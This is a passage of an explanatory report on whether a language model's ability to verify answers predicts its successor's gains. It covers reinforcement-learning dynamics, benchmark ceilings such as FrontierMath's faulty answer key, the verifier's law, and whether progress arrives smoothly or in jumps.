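To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on example solutions that displayed them and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did about as well as Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at roughly 30% to 35%, so writing longer answers wasn't enough. Examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones.

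They then pre-trained two versions of Llama further on mathematical text, one on text with many examples of these habits and the other on text with almost none. After reinforcement learning, the first version matched Qwen, while the second improved only a little.

This is the best evidence that something about checking in the current model affects how much it gains from the next round of training. But every set of examples that displayed the habits included backtracking (giving up on a failing approach), and the gains didn't depend on adding explicit checks to it, so the study doesn't show how much checking contributes by itself. The study also measured how often models checked, but not how often their checks were right. This hardly matters in Countdown, where a check only requires doing the arithmetic and comparing the result with the target, but it could matter a great deal in other tasks.

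In the earlier example, a model that redrafted until a draft passed its own check raised its accuracy from 30% to 63%. It gains less if it checks on only some problems, and nothing if its checks are useless, accepting right and wrong drafts equally often:

| Share of problems on which the model checks | Accuracy with accurate checks | Accuracy with useless checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 30% |
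| 100% | 63% | 30% |

A model that checks accurately but rarely could improve a lot through reinforcement learning, which can make an existing behavior more common. Llama was probably in this position on Countdown. More checking won't help if the checks are useless, and Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that most apparent checks in models' reasoning have little effect on the final answer.

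A successor therefore seems most likely to improve where the current model can check answers accurately but doesn't yet do so. Such cases may be less common now than in early 2025, since many reasoning models already check most of their answers.

### When solving comes first

In some tasks, models can produce good work that they struggle to judge. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. In one version of each task, they had to produce an answer, and in the other, they had to choose one from several options. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models was better than people at producing an answer but worse at choosing one.

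The quality of the wrong options greatly affected accuracy. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 always chose the correct summary when the wrong ones were about something else, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases.

The paradox is defined by comparison with people, however. A model that writes acceptable answers 90% of the time and chooses the right one 92% of the time would still fit the definition if people who write equally well choose correctly 99% of the time. For images, where separate models did the producing and the choosing, choosing was more accurate. The paper shows that good output is weak evidence of good judgment, but it doesn't show that models generally learn to solve before they learn to verify.

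Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 incorrect programs from online programming competitions and asked models to find an input on which each one failed. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on fewer than 9%, although, judging by its competition rating, it could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch. Giving it a correct program for comparison hardly helped.

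The comparison exaggerates the difference. A model could rightly reject a program without finding an input that breaks it, and finding one is itself a search. The researchers also chose errors that were hard to spot, favouring programs that had passed all the official tests before another competitor broke them. Even so, solving could plausibly improve faster than verification in programming, because when a test suite supplies the rewards, the solver can improve a great deal without ever learning to find bugs.

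Some kinds of checking don't seem to improve with size either. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) removed a necessary calculation from worked solutions and asked models whether the answer still followed. The models answered yes 78% to 99% of the time, and a model with 26 billion parameters did so more often (95%) than a much smaller one from the same family (78%). The larger model did flag 29% of solutions that contained an invented fact. But a reader who can fill in the missing step might reasonably say that the answer follows, so these figures are clearer evidence of insensitivity to gaps than of bad judgment.

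### How the order depends on the task

Putting this evidence together with the earlier results gives a rough guide:

| Kind of task | Order of the two skills | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Verification leads | Recognition needs less exposure |
| Puzzles with simple rules | Verification can lead | Checking is easy once a model can apply the rules |
| Mathematics with a final answer | Mostly together | Models often check by solving the problem again |
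| Multiplying matrices | Together | Checking takes about as much work as solving |
| Mathematical proofs | Mixed | Rejecting flawed proofs and accepting sound ones are partly separate skills |
| Finding subtle bugs in programs | Verification often lags | Test suites reward solving without teaching models to find errors |
| Creative writing | Verification probably leads | Judging a piece avoids the search for a good one |

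Puzzles are only a possible case of verification coming before solving, because most of the models that Song and colleagues tested couldn't make use of their own checks on sudoku. For mathematics, the evidence is mainly that verification and solving skill rise together, as Zhou and colleagues found on problems of medium difficulty. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also reports that models tended to verify more accurately on the tasks they were better at solving.

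For proofs, it is harder to tell which skill comes first. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5's verification seemed to be ahead of its solving, but in Kong and colleagues' test, skill at proving was a weak predictor of overall skill at verification.

The case that verification comes before solving in creative writing is mostly theoretical. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that originality makes good work especially hard to produce, because a writer has to move away from familiar solutions without losing quality, while a judge has only the finished piece to consider. This is plausible, and *The Future of Facts* cites evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. But a good story has no answer key, so a forecaster has to rely on someone else's taste to tell whether a model judges writing better than it writes. A successor trained on the model's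 preferences may also get better only at pleasing that model.

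## Forecasting the next released model

Most of the evidence so far comes from training runs. For released models, a search found no study that uses how well one model verifies answers to predict how much the next one improves. Indirect tests are possible because several benchmarks measure how well released models solve problems, grade solutions or perform when given many attempts.

### Solving and grading olympiad problems

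Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced IMO-Bench, which tests the same models on solving problems and grading proofs. It has 400 olympiad problems with short answers, 60 that need a full proof, and 1,000 finished proofs to grade. Human experts marked the proofs that the models wrote. To grade a proof, a model placed it in one of four categories, from correct to incorrect, without seeing a reference solution. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

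In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally good at writing proofs, but o3 was better at grading them. If grading ability predicts gains, o3's successor should have improved more. It improved much less:

| | o3 → GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model's grading accuracy | 54.0% | 44.3% |
| Short answers | 61.1% → 65.6% | 68.2% → 71.8% |
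| Basic proofs | 54.8% → 59.0% | 55.2% → 83.8% |
| Advanced proofs | 20.5% → 20.0% | 17.6% → 37.6% |

Two pairs of models are too few to settle the question, and the comparison isn't quite fair. Deep Think is arguably the same model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but using far more computation on each answer. The proofs also came from Google's internal models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore grading proofs from closely related models, which verifiers tend to grade leniently, while o3 was grading proofs from another company's models. If each model had graded its own proofs, o3's lead might have been smaller.

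A developer can also give the grader more help than this test allowed. When Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines, its average marks for 14 public models on the advanced problems correlated at 0.93 with the experts' marks. Averaging over 30 problems hides mistakes on individual proofs, so that figure isn't directly comparable with an accuracy of 44.3%. Still, a model's unaided grading score probably understates how well it can grade with its developer's help.

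Another way to forecast with verification is to let the current model check its work and measure how much its score rises. Huang and Yang's pipeline had Gemini 2.5 Pro check and revise its own proofs, which raised its score from 55.2% to 69.5% on the basic problems and from 17.6% to 24.8% on the advanced ones. These gains were half of Deep Think's improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the basic problems and about a third of it on the advanced ones.

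The forecast depends on how good the pipeline's search is, as with search in board games. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports more than double the score of Huang and Yang's pipeline on the advanced problems, with the same underlying model and about a tenth of the budget. If the older pipeline scored about 25% there too, a forecast based on the newer one would have exceeded Deep Think's actual score.

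Across the five models that took the grading test, better graders tended to write better proofs. The rank correlation with scores on the advanced problems was 0.5 for grading accuracy and 0.8 for the average size of the grading error. But both skills could simply reflect general ability, since Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers tend to be better verifiers overall. A verification score may therefore seem to predict the next release only because strong models have strong successors.

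### Early results from choosing among samples

Older results allow a test over a longer period. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and trained a grader to choose the best of 100 solutions to each problem. This raised the accuracy of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from about 33% to 55%. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used a grader that judged every step. The grader chose from 1,860 solutions to each problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of a sample of MATH problems, compared with 69.6% for a majority vote.

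Later models passed both scores with a single attempt. Qwen-2 72B solved 82% of GSM8K in Song and colleagues' experiments, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 97.3% of the same sample of MATH. A forecaster who expected future models to match, without a verifier, what current models could do with one would have been right, if a little cautious.

But the verifier may have had little to do with the improvement. In early 2022, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 57% of GSM8K in one attempt after researchers showed it a few examples of written-out reasoning. That was slightly better than GPT-3 with a verifier. PaLM was three times as large as GPT-3, and its developers had not trained it on solutions that a verifier had accepted.

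Scores on both benchmarks also had plenty of room to rise, so a forecaster who knew nothing about verifiers could have predicted improvement. A better test is whether progress was slower on tasks where verification didn't help. DeepSeek's large gain in factual recall, where self-verification had offered almost nothing, suggests that progress wasn't always slower on such tasks.

### The FrontierMath ceiling

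A forecaster with an answer key can skip the trained grader and count how many problems current models solve at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) applied this method to FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

The best single run had solved 29% of the 290 private problems in the main set. Over 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% at least once. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added only 1.5, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5's total would level off below 50%. Pooling 127 runs of various models raised the total to 57%, and the estimated ceiling with more attempts by all of them was 70%. About 10% of the problems might be faulty, so the models probably could not solve the remaining 20% or so.

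Eleven months later, the best model scored 94%, according to Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The ceiling looks far too low, but much of the difference between it and that score came from the answer key.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a repaired version of the benchmark from June 2026. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in the main set and removed five, so about 43% had contained an error. If correct answers to all of these had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 57%, the same share that models had solved at least once by October 2025. The match may be partly luck, because some errors may not have affected scoring. An earlier notice, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, put fatal errors at about a third of all the problems, which would limit a perfect solver to about 67%. By either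 estimate, 70% was a reasonable ceiling for scores on the original test, though not for the models' mathematical ability.

An external checker that wrongly rejects the correct answers to a third of problems has a true positive rate (TPR) of about 67%. More attempts at those problems don't help, because the checker rejects the correct answer every time. Epoch AI picked ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and all of them failed. A faulty answer key would have given the same result even if GPT-5 had solved the problems every time, so the failures were weaker evidence than they seemed that the problems were beyond GPT-5.

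Scores rose substantially after the repair. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on the original main set. On the repaired set, GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computation, scored 87.7%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's summary of published scores. The same summary reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems. These scores come from different sources and have wide margins of error, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that the repair raised scores across the board and left the rankings similar. A large part of the rise from 29% to 94% therefore came from a better checker.

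On FrontierMath Tier 4, whether any earlier model had solved a problem was a very good guide to whether GPT-5.2 Pro would solve it. Earlier models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems in the original version. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85%) and four of the other 35 (11%).

It predicted the gain less well. The previous best run had solved nine problems, all of them among the 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including six to eight that the previous best run had missed. Four of those, or between half and two thirds, were problems that no model had solved before.

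GPT-5.4 Pro set the next record at 38%, or 18 problems, but only one of those had never been solved by a model before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* adds that the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

A ceiling estimated from repeated attempts also applies only to fixed tools and a fixed amount of thinking, and a new release can change both. In the October 2025 experiment, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had, probably because it could search the web. Letting GPT-5 use ten times as many tokens raised its score from 25% to 29%.

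A ceiling also counts problems that a model solves very rarely as failures. Epoch AI calculates that a model that gets each step right half the time would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving a ten-step problem once. With 32 attempts, it would probably fail every time.

### The verifier's law as a forecast

Epoch AI's ceiling concerned particular problems, whereas the verifier's law is a forecast about whole fields. Wei expects AI training to be easiest on tasks that meet five conditions:

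1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei predicted that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions, and pointed out that it had already solved most established benchmarks. But Wei noted that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. We therefore can't use popular benchmarks to learn whether AI improves more slowly on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because they include so few of those tasks.

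The law's most impressive success has been in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day.

A Lean proof meets the first four conditions well. It does worse on the fifth, because a nearly finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still not a proof. Lean can check each lemma, though, which gives some measure of progress.

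The same month, Kelly and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy and whose answers are easy to check. Yet the five best of 18 models averaged only 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text.

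This isn't a clear failure of the law, because the five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and the exam's makers had chosen questions that some model had already got wrong. But a forecaster who ranked tasks by how easily a program can check them would not have expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before reliable answers to easy questions about pictures. A checker can reward a model for reading a picture correctly, but more reasoning won't supply a detail that the model failed to take in.

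The law is also hard to disprove, because a checkable task that AI hasn't solved may be impossible, or AI may solve it next year. To be useful to a forecaster, the law would need to predict which of two checkable tasks AI will improve at first, or by how much.

An older forecast based on checkability failed. In 2013, Frey and Osborne argued that computers would do best where people could specify a problem and readily evaluate success. As Epoch AI recounts, language models then learned to do many things that nobody had specified in this way, largely by predicting text. Clear criteria matter again today, but now because reinforcement learning can use them as rewards. How well checkability predicts progress therefore depends on how developers train their models, which could change again.

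### Progress without an automatic checker

On IMO-Bench, models sometimes improved more on proofs, which no program can check, than on short answers, which can be checked against a key. If checkers drive progress, the gains on proofs should have been smaller. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Deep Think, scores rose by 3.6 points on short answers, 28.6 on basic proofs and 20 on advanced proofs. From o3 to GPT-5, they rose by 4.5 points on short answers and 4.2 on basic proofs, but fell slightly on advanced proofs.

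The law explains the starting levels better. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68% of short answers right but earned only 55% of the marks on basic proofs and 18% on advanced ones. Tasks that are easy to check may improve early and leave less room for later gains. At that point, a forecaster should expect the larger gains on tasks that are harder to check, if a trained grader can supply the rewards.

Models have kept improving on proofs since then. The second batch of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, came out in June 2026, and the best model got six or seven of the ten questions right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). With so few questions, the test can only roughly measure the gain from one release to the next.

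Human preferences provide some evidence outside mathematics. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to all kinds of requests, many of which have no answer key, and choose the one they like better. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found that the ratings of the best models rose almost in a straight line with release date, which accounted for at least 91% of the variation. However, developers train models on human preferences, so these tasks do have a verifier of sorts.

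Forecasters can't easily measure how much models have improved at tasks such as writing novels or planning a company's strategy, because there is no agreed way to judge the results. Progress may look faster on checkable tasks partly because it is easier to measure there.

### Where developers invest

Companies also put more effort into tasks with good checkers, which makes it hard to tell how much the checker itself contributes. Suppose a company invests heavily in 80% of checkable tasks and 20% of uncheckable ones, and lightly in the rest. Heavy investment adds 20 points to a score, light investment adds 5, and checkability has no effect of its own. The average gain is then 17 points on checkable tasks and 8 on uncheckable ones. A forecaster who ignored investment would conclude that a checker adds 9 points.

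The forecast would still be right about which tasks improve, as long as companies kept investing in the same way. It would be wrong if a company spent heavily on a task that is hard to check, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did with proofs. Companies also build checkers for the tasks they want to improve, so a good checker may be a sign that they are already investing in that task.

AI companies can all use programs to check much of the work in mathematics and software engineering, but their models differ in which field they do better. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models have consistently done better at software engineering than their general ability would suggest, and worse at mathematics, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the opposite profile in September 2026, with a record score in mathematics and a lower score than Claude Fable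 5.1 in software engineering. The difference therefore probably comes from the companies' priorities, data or methods.

Access to a benchmark could be another advantage. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has most of its problems and solutions, but this doesn't seem to have inflated its scores much. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems to which OpenAI had the solutions and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those OpenAI hadn't. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

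Size and data are harder to account for, because companies rarely publish them. A forecaster could compare many tasks within a single pair of releases and check whether the successor improved most on the tasks that the earlier model verified best. This would help because the change in size and architecture is the same for every task. Data would still be a problem, because a company may add a lot of text on one subject and none on another.

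### Comparison with trends

A verification score also has to improve on forecasts from past trends. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The table gives their median forecasts, with the gains calculated from the best scores at the time:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
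|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 16.3 points | 9.2 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 16 points | 16.7 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35.5 points | 48.1 points |

The forecasters did quite well at telling which scores would rise most. They expected the largest gains on OSWorld and Cybench, and those are where the largest gains came. They were less accurate about the size of the gains, overestimating the one on SWE-bench Verified by more than three quarters and predicting little more than half of the one on Cybench. (Some had seen an earlier starting score for SWE-bench Verified of 55%, so they were in effect predicting an even larger gain.)

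Programs score all four benchmarks, so the existence of a checker can't explain why one rose by 9 points and another by 48. Room for improvement explains part of the difference, because scores on SWE-bench Verified started much higher. But models still eliminated a smaller share of the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified, about a third compared with nearly three quarters on Cybench.

The result on SWE-bench Verified is surprising because companies optimised their models for the benchmark and tests could check every attempt. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems kept the score near 80%, since other analyses put the error rate at 5–10%. In Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, which is almost the same as the median forecast. A ceiling estimated from repeated attempts would therefore have been too high by about as much as the median forecast was.

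Pimpale and colleagues made a more formal forecast for the same benchmark. They used release dates to predict Chatbot Arena ratings, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. For the start of 2026, they predicted 54% for models in a simple setup and 87% for models with the best available tools and prompts. The actual best score was 80.9%, so the 87% forecast was about 6 points too high.

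In tests on past models, this method's typical error was 9.5 points. That is reasonable for a forecast of the next model's level, but slightly more than the whole gain on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

Forecasts based on trends can also be too low when progress speeds up. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025, before the answer key was repaired. Todd blames the error on averaging the faster trend since 2024 with the slower one before it, and on expecting steady gains in points, when going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

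Epoch AI had extrapolated more boldly, expecting a score of 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on the original problems that spring, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the repaired problems in June. The forecast was therefore much too high or much too low, depending on which version of the problems was used to check the models.

Verification scores could help reduce these forecasting errors. If models at the end of 2024 had been unusually good at recognising successful attacks in Cybench, but no better at recognising correct fixes in SWE-bench Verified than their solving ability suggested, a forecaster could have raised the Cybench forecast and lowered the SWE-bench Verified one. To test this, researchers would need to give those models correct and incorrect attempts at both kinds of task, measure J for each, and compare the results with the forecast errors,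 which were a 20-point underestimate for Cybench and a 7-point overestimate for SWE-bench Verified.

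## Whether gains arrive smoothly or in jumps

Trend forecasts fail when progress suddenly speeds up, so a forecaster needs to know whether training on checked answers makes sudden speedups more likely. One view is that such training makes progress steadier and easier to predict. A forecaster can measure much of what will limit a round of training before it starts, such as the current model's pass@k and the verifier's error rates. Gains from self-training have also tended to shrink along a smooth exponential curve.

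The opposite view is that progress will come in jumps. A checker has nothing to reward until the model gets its first answers right, so a model can train for a long time without visible progress and then improve quickly. And when someone builds a checker for a field that had none, developers can start training on the whole field at once.

Both views could be right, because a sudden gain can still be predictable. A forecaster needs to know whether some earlier measurement predicts when the gain will happen.

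### Calculating when a jump will come

Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO has an exact solution when the checker is perfect. If s is the model's success rate on a problem, define

φ(s) = (1 − 2s) / √(s(1 − s))

This quantity falls by η/2 with every step, where η is the learning rate. The number of steps needed to go from one success rate to another is therefore

steps = (2/η) × [φ(starting rate) − φ(final rate)]

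Suppose a model initially solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Then φ is about 100 at the start, 2.67 at a success rate of 10%, and −2.67 at 90%. Reaching 10% takes about 195/η steps, and going from 10% to 90% takes only about 11/η. If reaching 90% took 1,000 steps in total, the model's success rate would be 0.04% after 500 steps, 1% after 880, and 10% after 950.

Almost nothing seems to happen for about 95% of the run, but a forecaster who knew the starting rate and the learning rate could have calculated the timing of the jump before training began.

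The equation describes average behaviour and leaves out the luck of sampling. It also assumes groups so large that they always contain the true share of correct answers. When correct answers are very rare, GRPO's formula would then give each one a huge advantage, about 100 at a success rate of 1 in 10,000. In a group of 16, the advantage can't exceed 3.87. Repeating the calculation with groups of 16, still averaging over luck, gives much longer waits:

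| Starting success rate | Steps to reach 10%, very large groups | Steps to reach 10%, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14/η | 27/η |
| 1 in 1,000 | 58/η | 260/η |
| 1 in 10,000 | 195/η | 2,600/η |

The climb from 10% to 90% takes about the same time in both cases, so small groups make the jump look even more abrupt. A single run could also be well ahead of or behind the average, because the first few correct answers come by chance.

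The bigger practical problem is measuring the starting rate. If a forecaster samples 10,000 answers and finds one correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Even with very large groups, the model would then reach 10% after between 80/η and 1,250/η steps. Finding ten correct answers in 100,000 would narrow the range to between 140/η and 280/η steps, which is a useful forecast but requires a lot of sampling for a single problem.

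If none of the 10,000 answers is correct, the forecaster can say only that the model probably needs at least 110/η steps, and no number of steps will be enough if its true rate is zero.

### A plateau in a real training run

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a jump of this kind in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it so that no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of problems, the program had to accept every tape that contained a given sequence of colours. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters had a pass@128 of zero on these problems.

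GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only fully correct programs. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct. When they used partial credit only as a warm-up and then returned to all-or-nothing rewards, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before climbing abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, so those 450 steps included about 350,000 attempts.

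The failed run and the successful one started from the same model, so a forecaster couldn't have used that model's pass@128 to predict which run would work. The partial score was misleading too, because it stopped rising well before the model mastered the task. The share of fully correct programs just after the warm-up would have been a better measurement, though estimating a rate that low takes tens of thousands of attempts.

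A jump on one kind of problem is also weak evidence about performance on others. On separate tasks that involved simulating bouncing balls, models trained by reinforcement learning did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations, but they remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### Gaps in difficulty

Some training runs improve steadily with the same all-or-nothing rewards. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trace the difference between steady gains and jumps to the mix of training problems.

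Their theory concerns a very simple network that can already carry out each step of a problem but has to learn to chain the steps together, with a reward only for a correct final answer. They prove that the network can learn short chains this way, but that beyond a certain length an untrained network gets almost no signal to learn from. Training on a mixture of lengths can get around this. Slightly longer problems come within reach while the network is still learning from shorter ones, so it keeps improving from one length to the next. If the next length is many times longer, the network learns all it can from the short problems before the longer ones come within reach, and progress stalls for a long time before it jumps.

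For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 98% of two-step problems but only 0.7% of 500-step ones. If the training set contains only those two lengths, the model has almost nothing left to learn from the short problems and rarely earns a reward on the long ones. It would solve 82% of 20-step problems and 37% of 100-step ones, so adding these would give it plenty to learn from.

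The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers with different numbers of digits. When the lengths were evenly spread, the models progressed steadily from easy problems to hard ones. When there were large gaps between lengths, accuracy on the longer numbers either stayed flat for long periods before jumping or never rose.

A forecaster could look for such gaps by measuring the current model's success rate on every training problem. If the model nearly always solves half of them and almost never solves the rest, the next gains will probably arrive slowly and then abruptly. But the theory assumes the model has already learned the individual steps. A missing skill would also cause a plateau, and a better mix of lengths might not end it. Outsiders rarely know which problems a company trains on.

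Developers can fill the gaps themselves. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 programs that each produce an endless supply of problems and check the answers. One gives the model a list of numbers to sort and makes the list longer as the model improves. Each program starts with its easiest problems and moves up one level whenever the model gets at least 90% right at the hardest level so far.

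When the researchers fixed the difficulty instead, the model either ran out of useful problems early or spent much of its training on unsuitable ones. They also tested the method on a small model that was no longer improving much from earlier reinforcement learning. Training on all 400 programs raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation.

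With this method, accuracy on the training problems is a poor measure of progress, because the problems get harder whenever accuracy gets high. The difficulty level is a better measure, since it rises one step at a time and has no fixed maximum, so a forecaster could extrapolate it like any other trend. But this works only where someone can write a program that makes problems gradually harder. That is easy for sorting lists, but it is much less clear how to do it for writing a good research proposal.

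### Early signs in failed attempts

Even when the training set is well mixed, a model often fails a problem for many steps and then suddenly produces a correct answer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked in the failed attempts for signs that a correct answer was coming. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten updates and compared its failures on problems it soon solved with its failures on those it did not.

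At the start of an answer, the model was more uncertain about what to write next if it would soon solve the problem. The researchers measured this with a ratio:

early uncertainty = average over the first 20% of the answer / average over the whole answer

The quantity they average is roughly the number of next words to which the model gives a substantial probability at each point. A plausible explanation is that a model that still tries different approaches may happen on the right one, while a model that always starts with the same wrong approach will keep failing.

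The signal seems to be useful in training. When every attempt at a problem failed, the researchers gave the largest penalties to attempts with high early uncertainty, since the model could change those most easily. This raised pass@256 by 10 points on AIME 2024 (about three problems) and by 6.6 points on AIME 2025 (about two problems).

Some of the jumps may be luck, though. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. A model with a constant 1% chance of success per attempt passes that test 47% of the time. If it is tested twice, it will fail the first test and pass the second about a quarter of the time without having learned anything. To tell learning from luck, a forecaster has to count the problems a model stops solving as well as those it newly solves. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved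 to solved, but 116 went the other way. Gains exceeded losses by a wider margin on a separate set of hard problems, where the model newly solved 12 and stopped solving about 5.

### Why a benchmark can rise smoothly

Sudden gains on single problems can still add up to a smooth curve if they come at different times. The solution to Rad and colleagues' equation shows how. Imagine two benchmarks. In the mixed one, a fifth of the problems start at each of five success rates: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,500, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000. In the uniform one, every problem starts at 1 in 10,000. With very large groups, average accuracy would develop like this:

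| Training steps | Mixed benchmark | Uniform benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 50/η | 20% | 0.02% |
| 100/η | 50% | 0.04% |
| 150/η | 79% | 0.2% |
| 200/η | 90% | 50% |
| 250/η | 100% | 100% |

Success on each problem jumps in both cases, but the overall score jumps only on the uniform benchmark. A forecaster could extrapolate the mixed benchmark's score from the first few rows, although a straight line would soon pass 100%. But the first four scores on the uniform benchmark would all round to zero.

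Real benchmarks probably fall somewhere between the two. Scores on their problems are likely to jump together if the problems all depend on one missing skill, or if a faulty answer key has been rejecting correct answers, as happened with FrontierMath. Averaging can't smooth the gains when a benchmark consists of one long task that a model either completes or doesn't.

Whether gains look smooth also depends on how often anyone measures them. A company may train for thousands of steps between two releases. If it released one model at the start of this table and its successor at the end, even the mixed benchmark would seem to jump from 0% to 100%.

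### Partial progress

Other jumps come from how people score a task. A researcher gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each to reproduce a published machine-learning experiment. In the experiment, a small network has to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one picking those that favor the right digit and the other picking those that favor a wrong one.

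Almost every model before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment, while all three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. But the researcher had also listed 14 requirements for a correct program, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close. One typical mistake was a missing minus sign, which made the two programs cooperate when they should have competed.

A simple calculation shows how steady progress on the parts can look like a jump in the whole. If a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with the same probability, its chance of meeting all of them is:

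| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 99% | 87% |

Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern should be similar. A forecaster who tracked the left column would have had years of warning.

The experiment also suggests that a task can become checkable as models improve. The earliest programs were so far from correct that the checklist of 14 requirements would hardly have separated better attempts from worse ones. Once models could write partly correct programs, a developer could have used the same checklist as a reward. Checkability here depended partly on the model attempting the task, whereas Wei's law treats it mainly as a property of the task itself.

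The checklist was possible because this is a single task with a known solution. It is much harder to define partial progress on research that nobody has done yet.

### New checkers

When someone writes a checker for a field that had none, models can start to look much better before any retraining. Suppose a model can prove a certain kind of theorem in 1% of its attempts. Without a checker, someone would have to read about 100 attempts to find one good proof, so the model is nearly useless. With a reliable checker, the developer can run 300 attempts, keep whatever passes, and get at least one proof 95% of the time. Training on the accepted proofs can then raise the 1% success rate.

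People are building checkers for problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI has written programs that check solutions to a set of open problems, and it sells access to them. One of the problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Checking a proposed grid is trivial, but nobody has found a correct one. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents on open problems, lists 57,410 of them. About 3% already have a precise statement in Lean, which the rest will need before Lean can check a proof.

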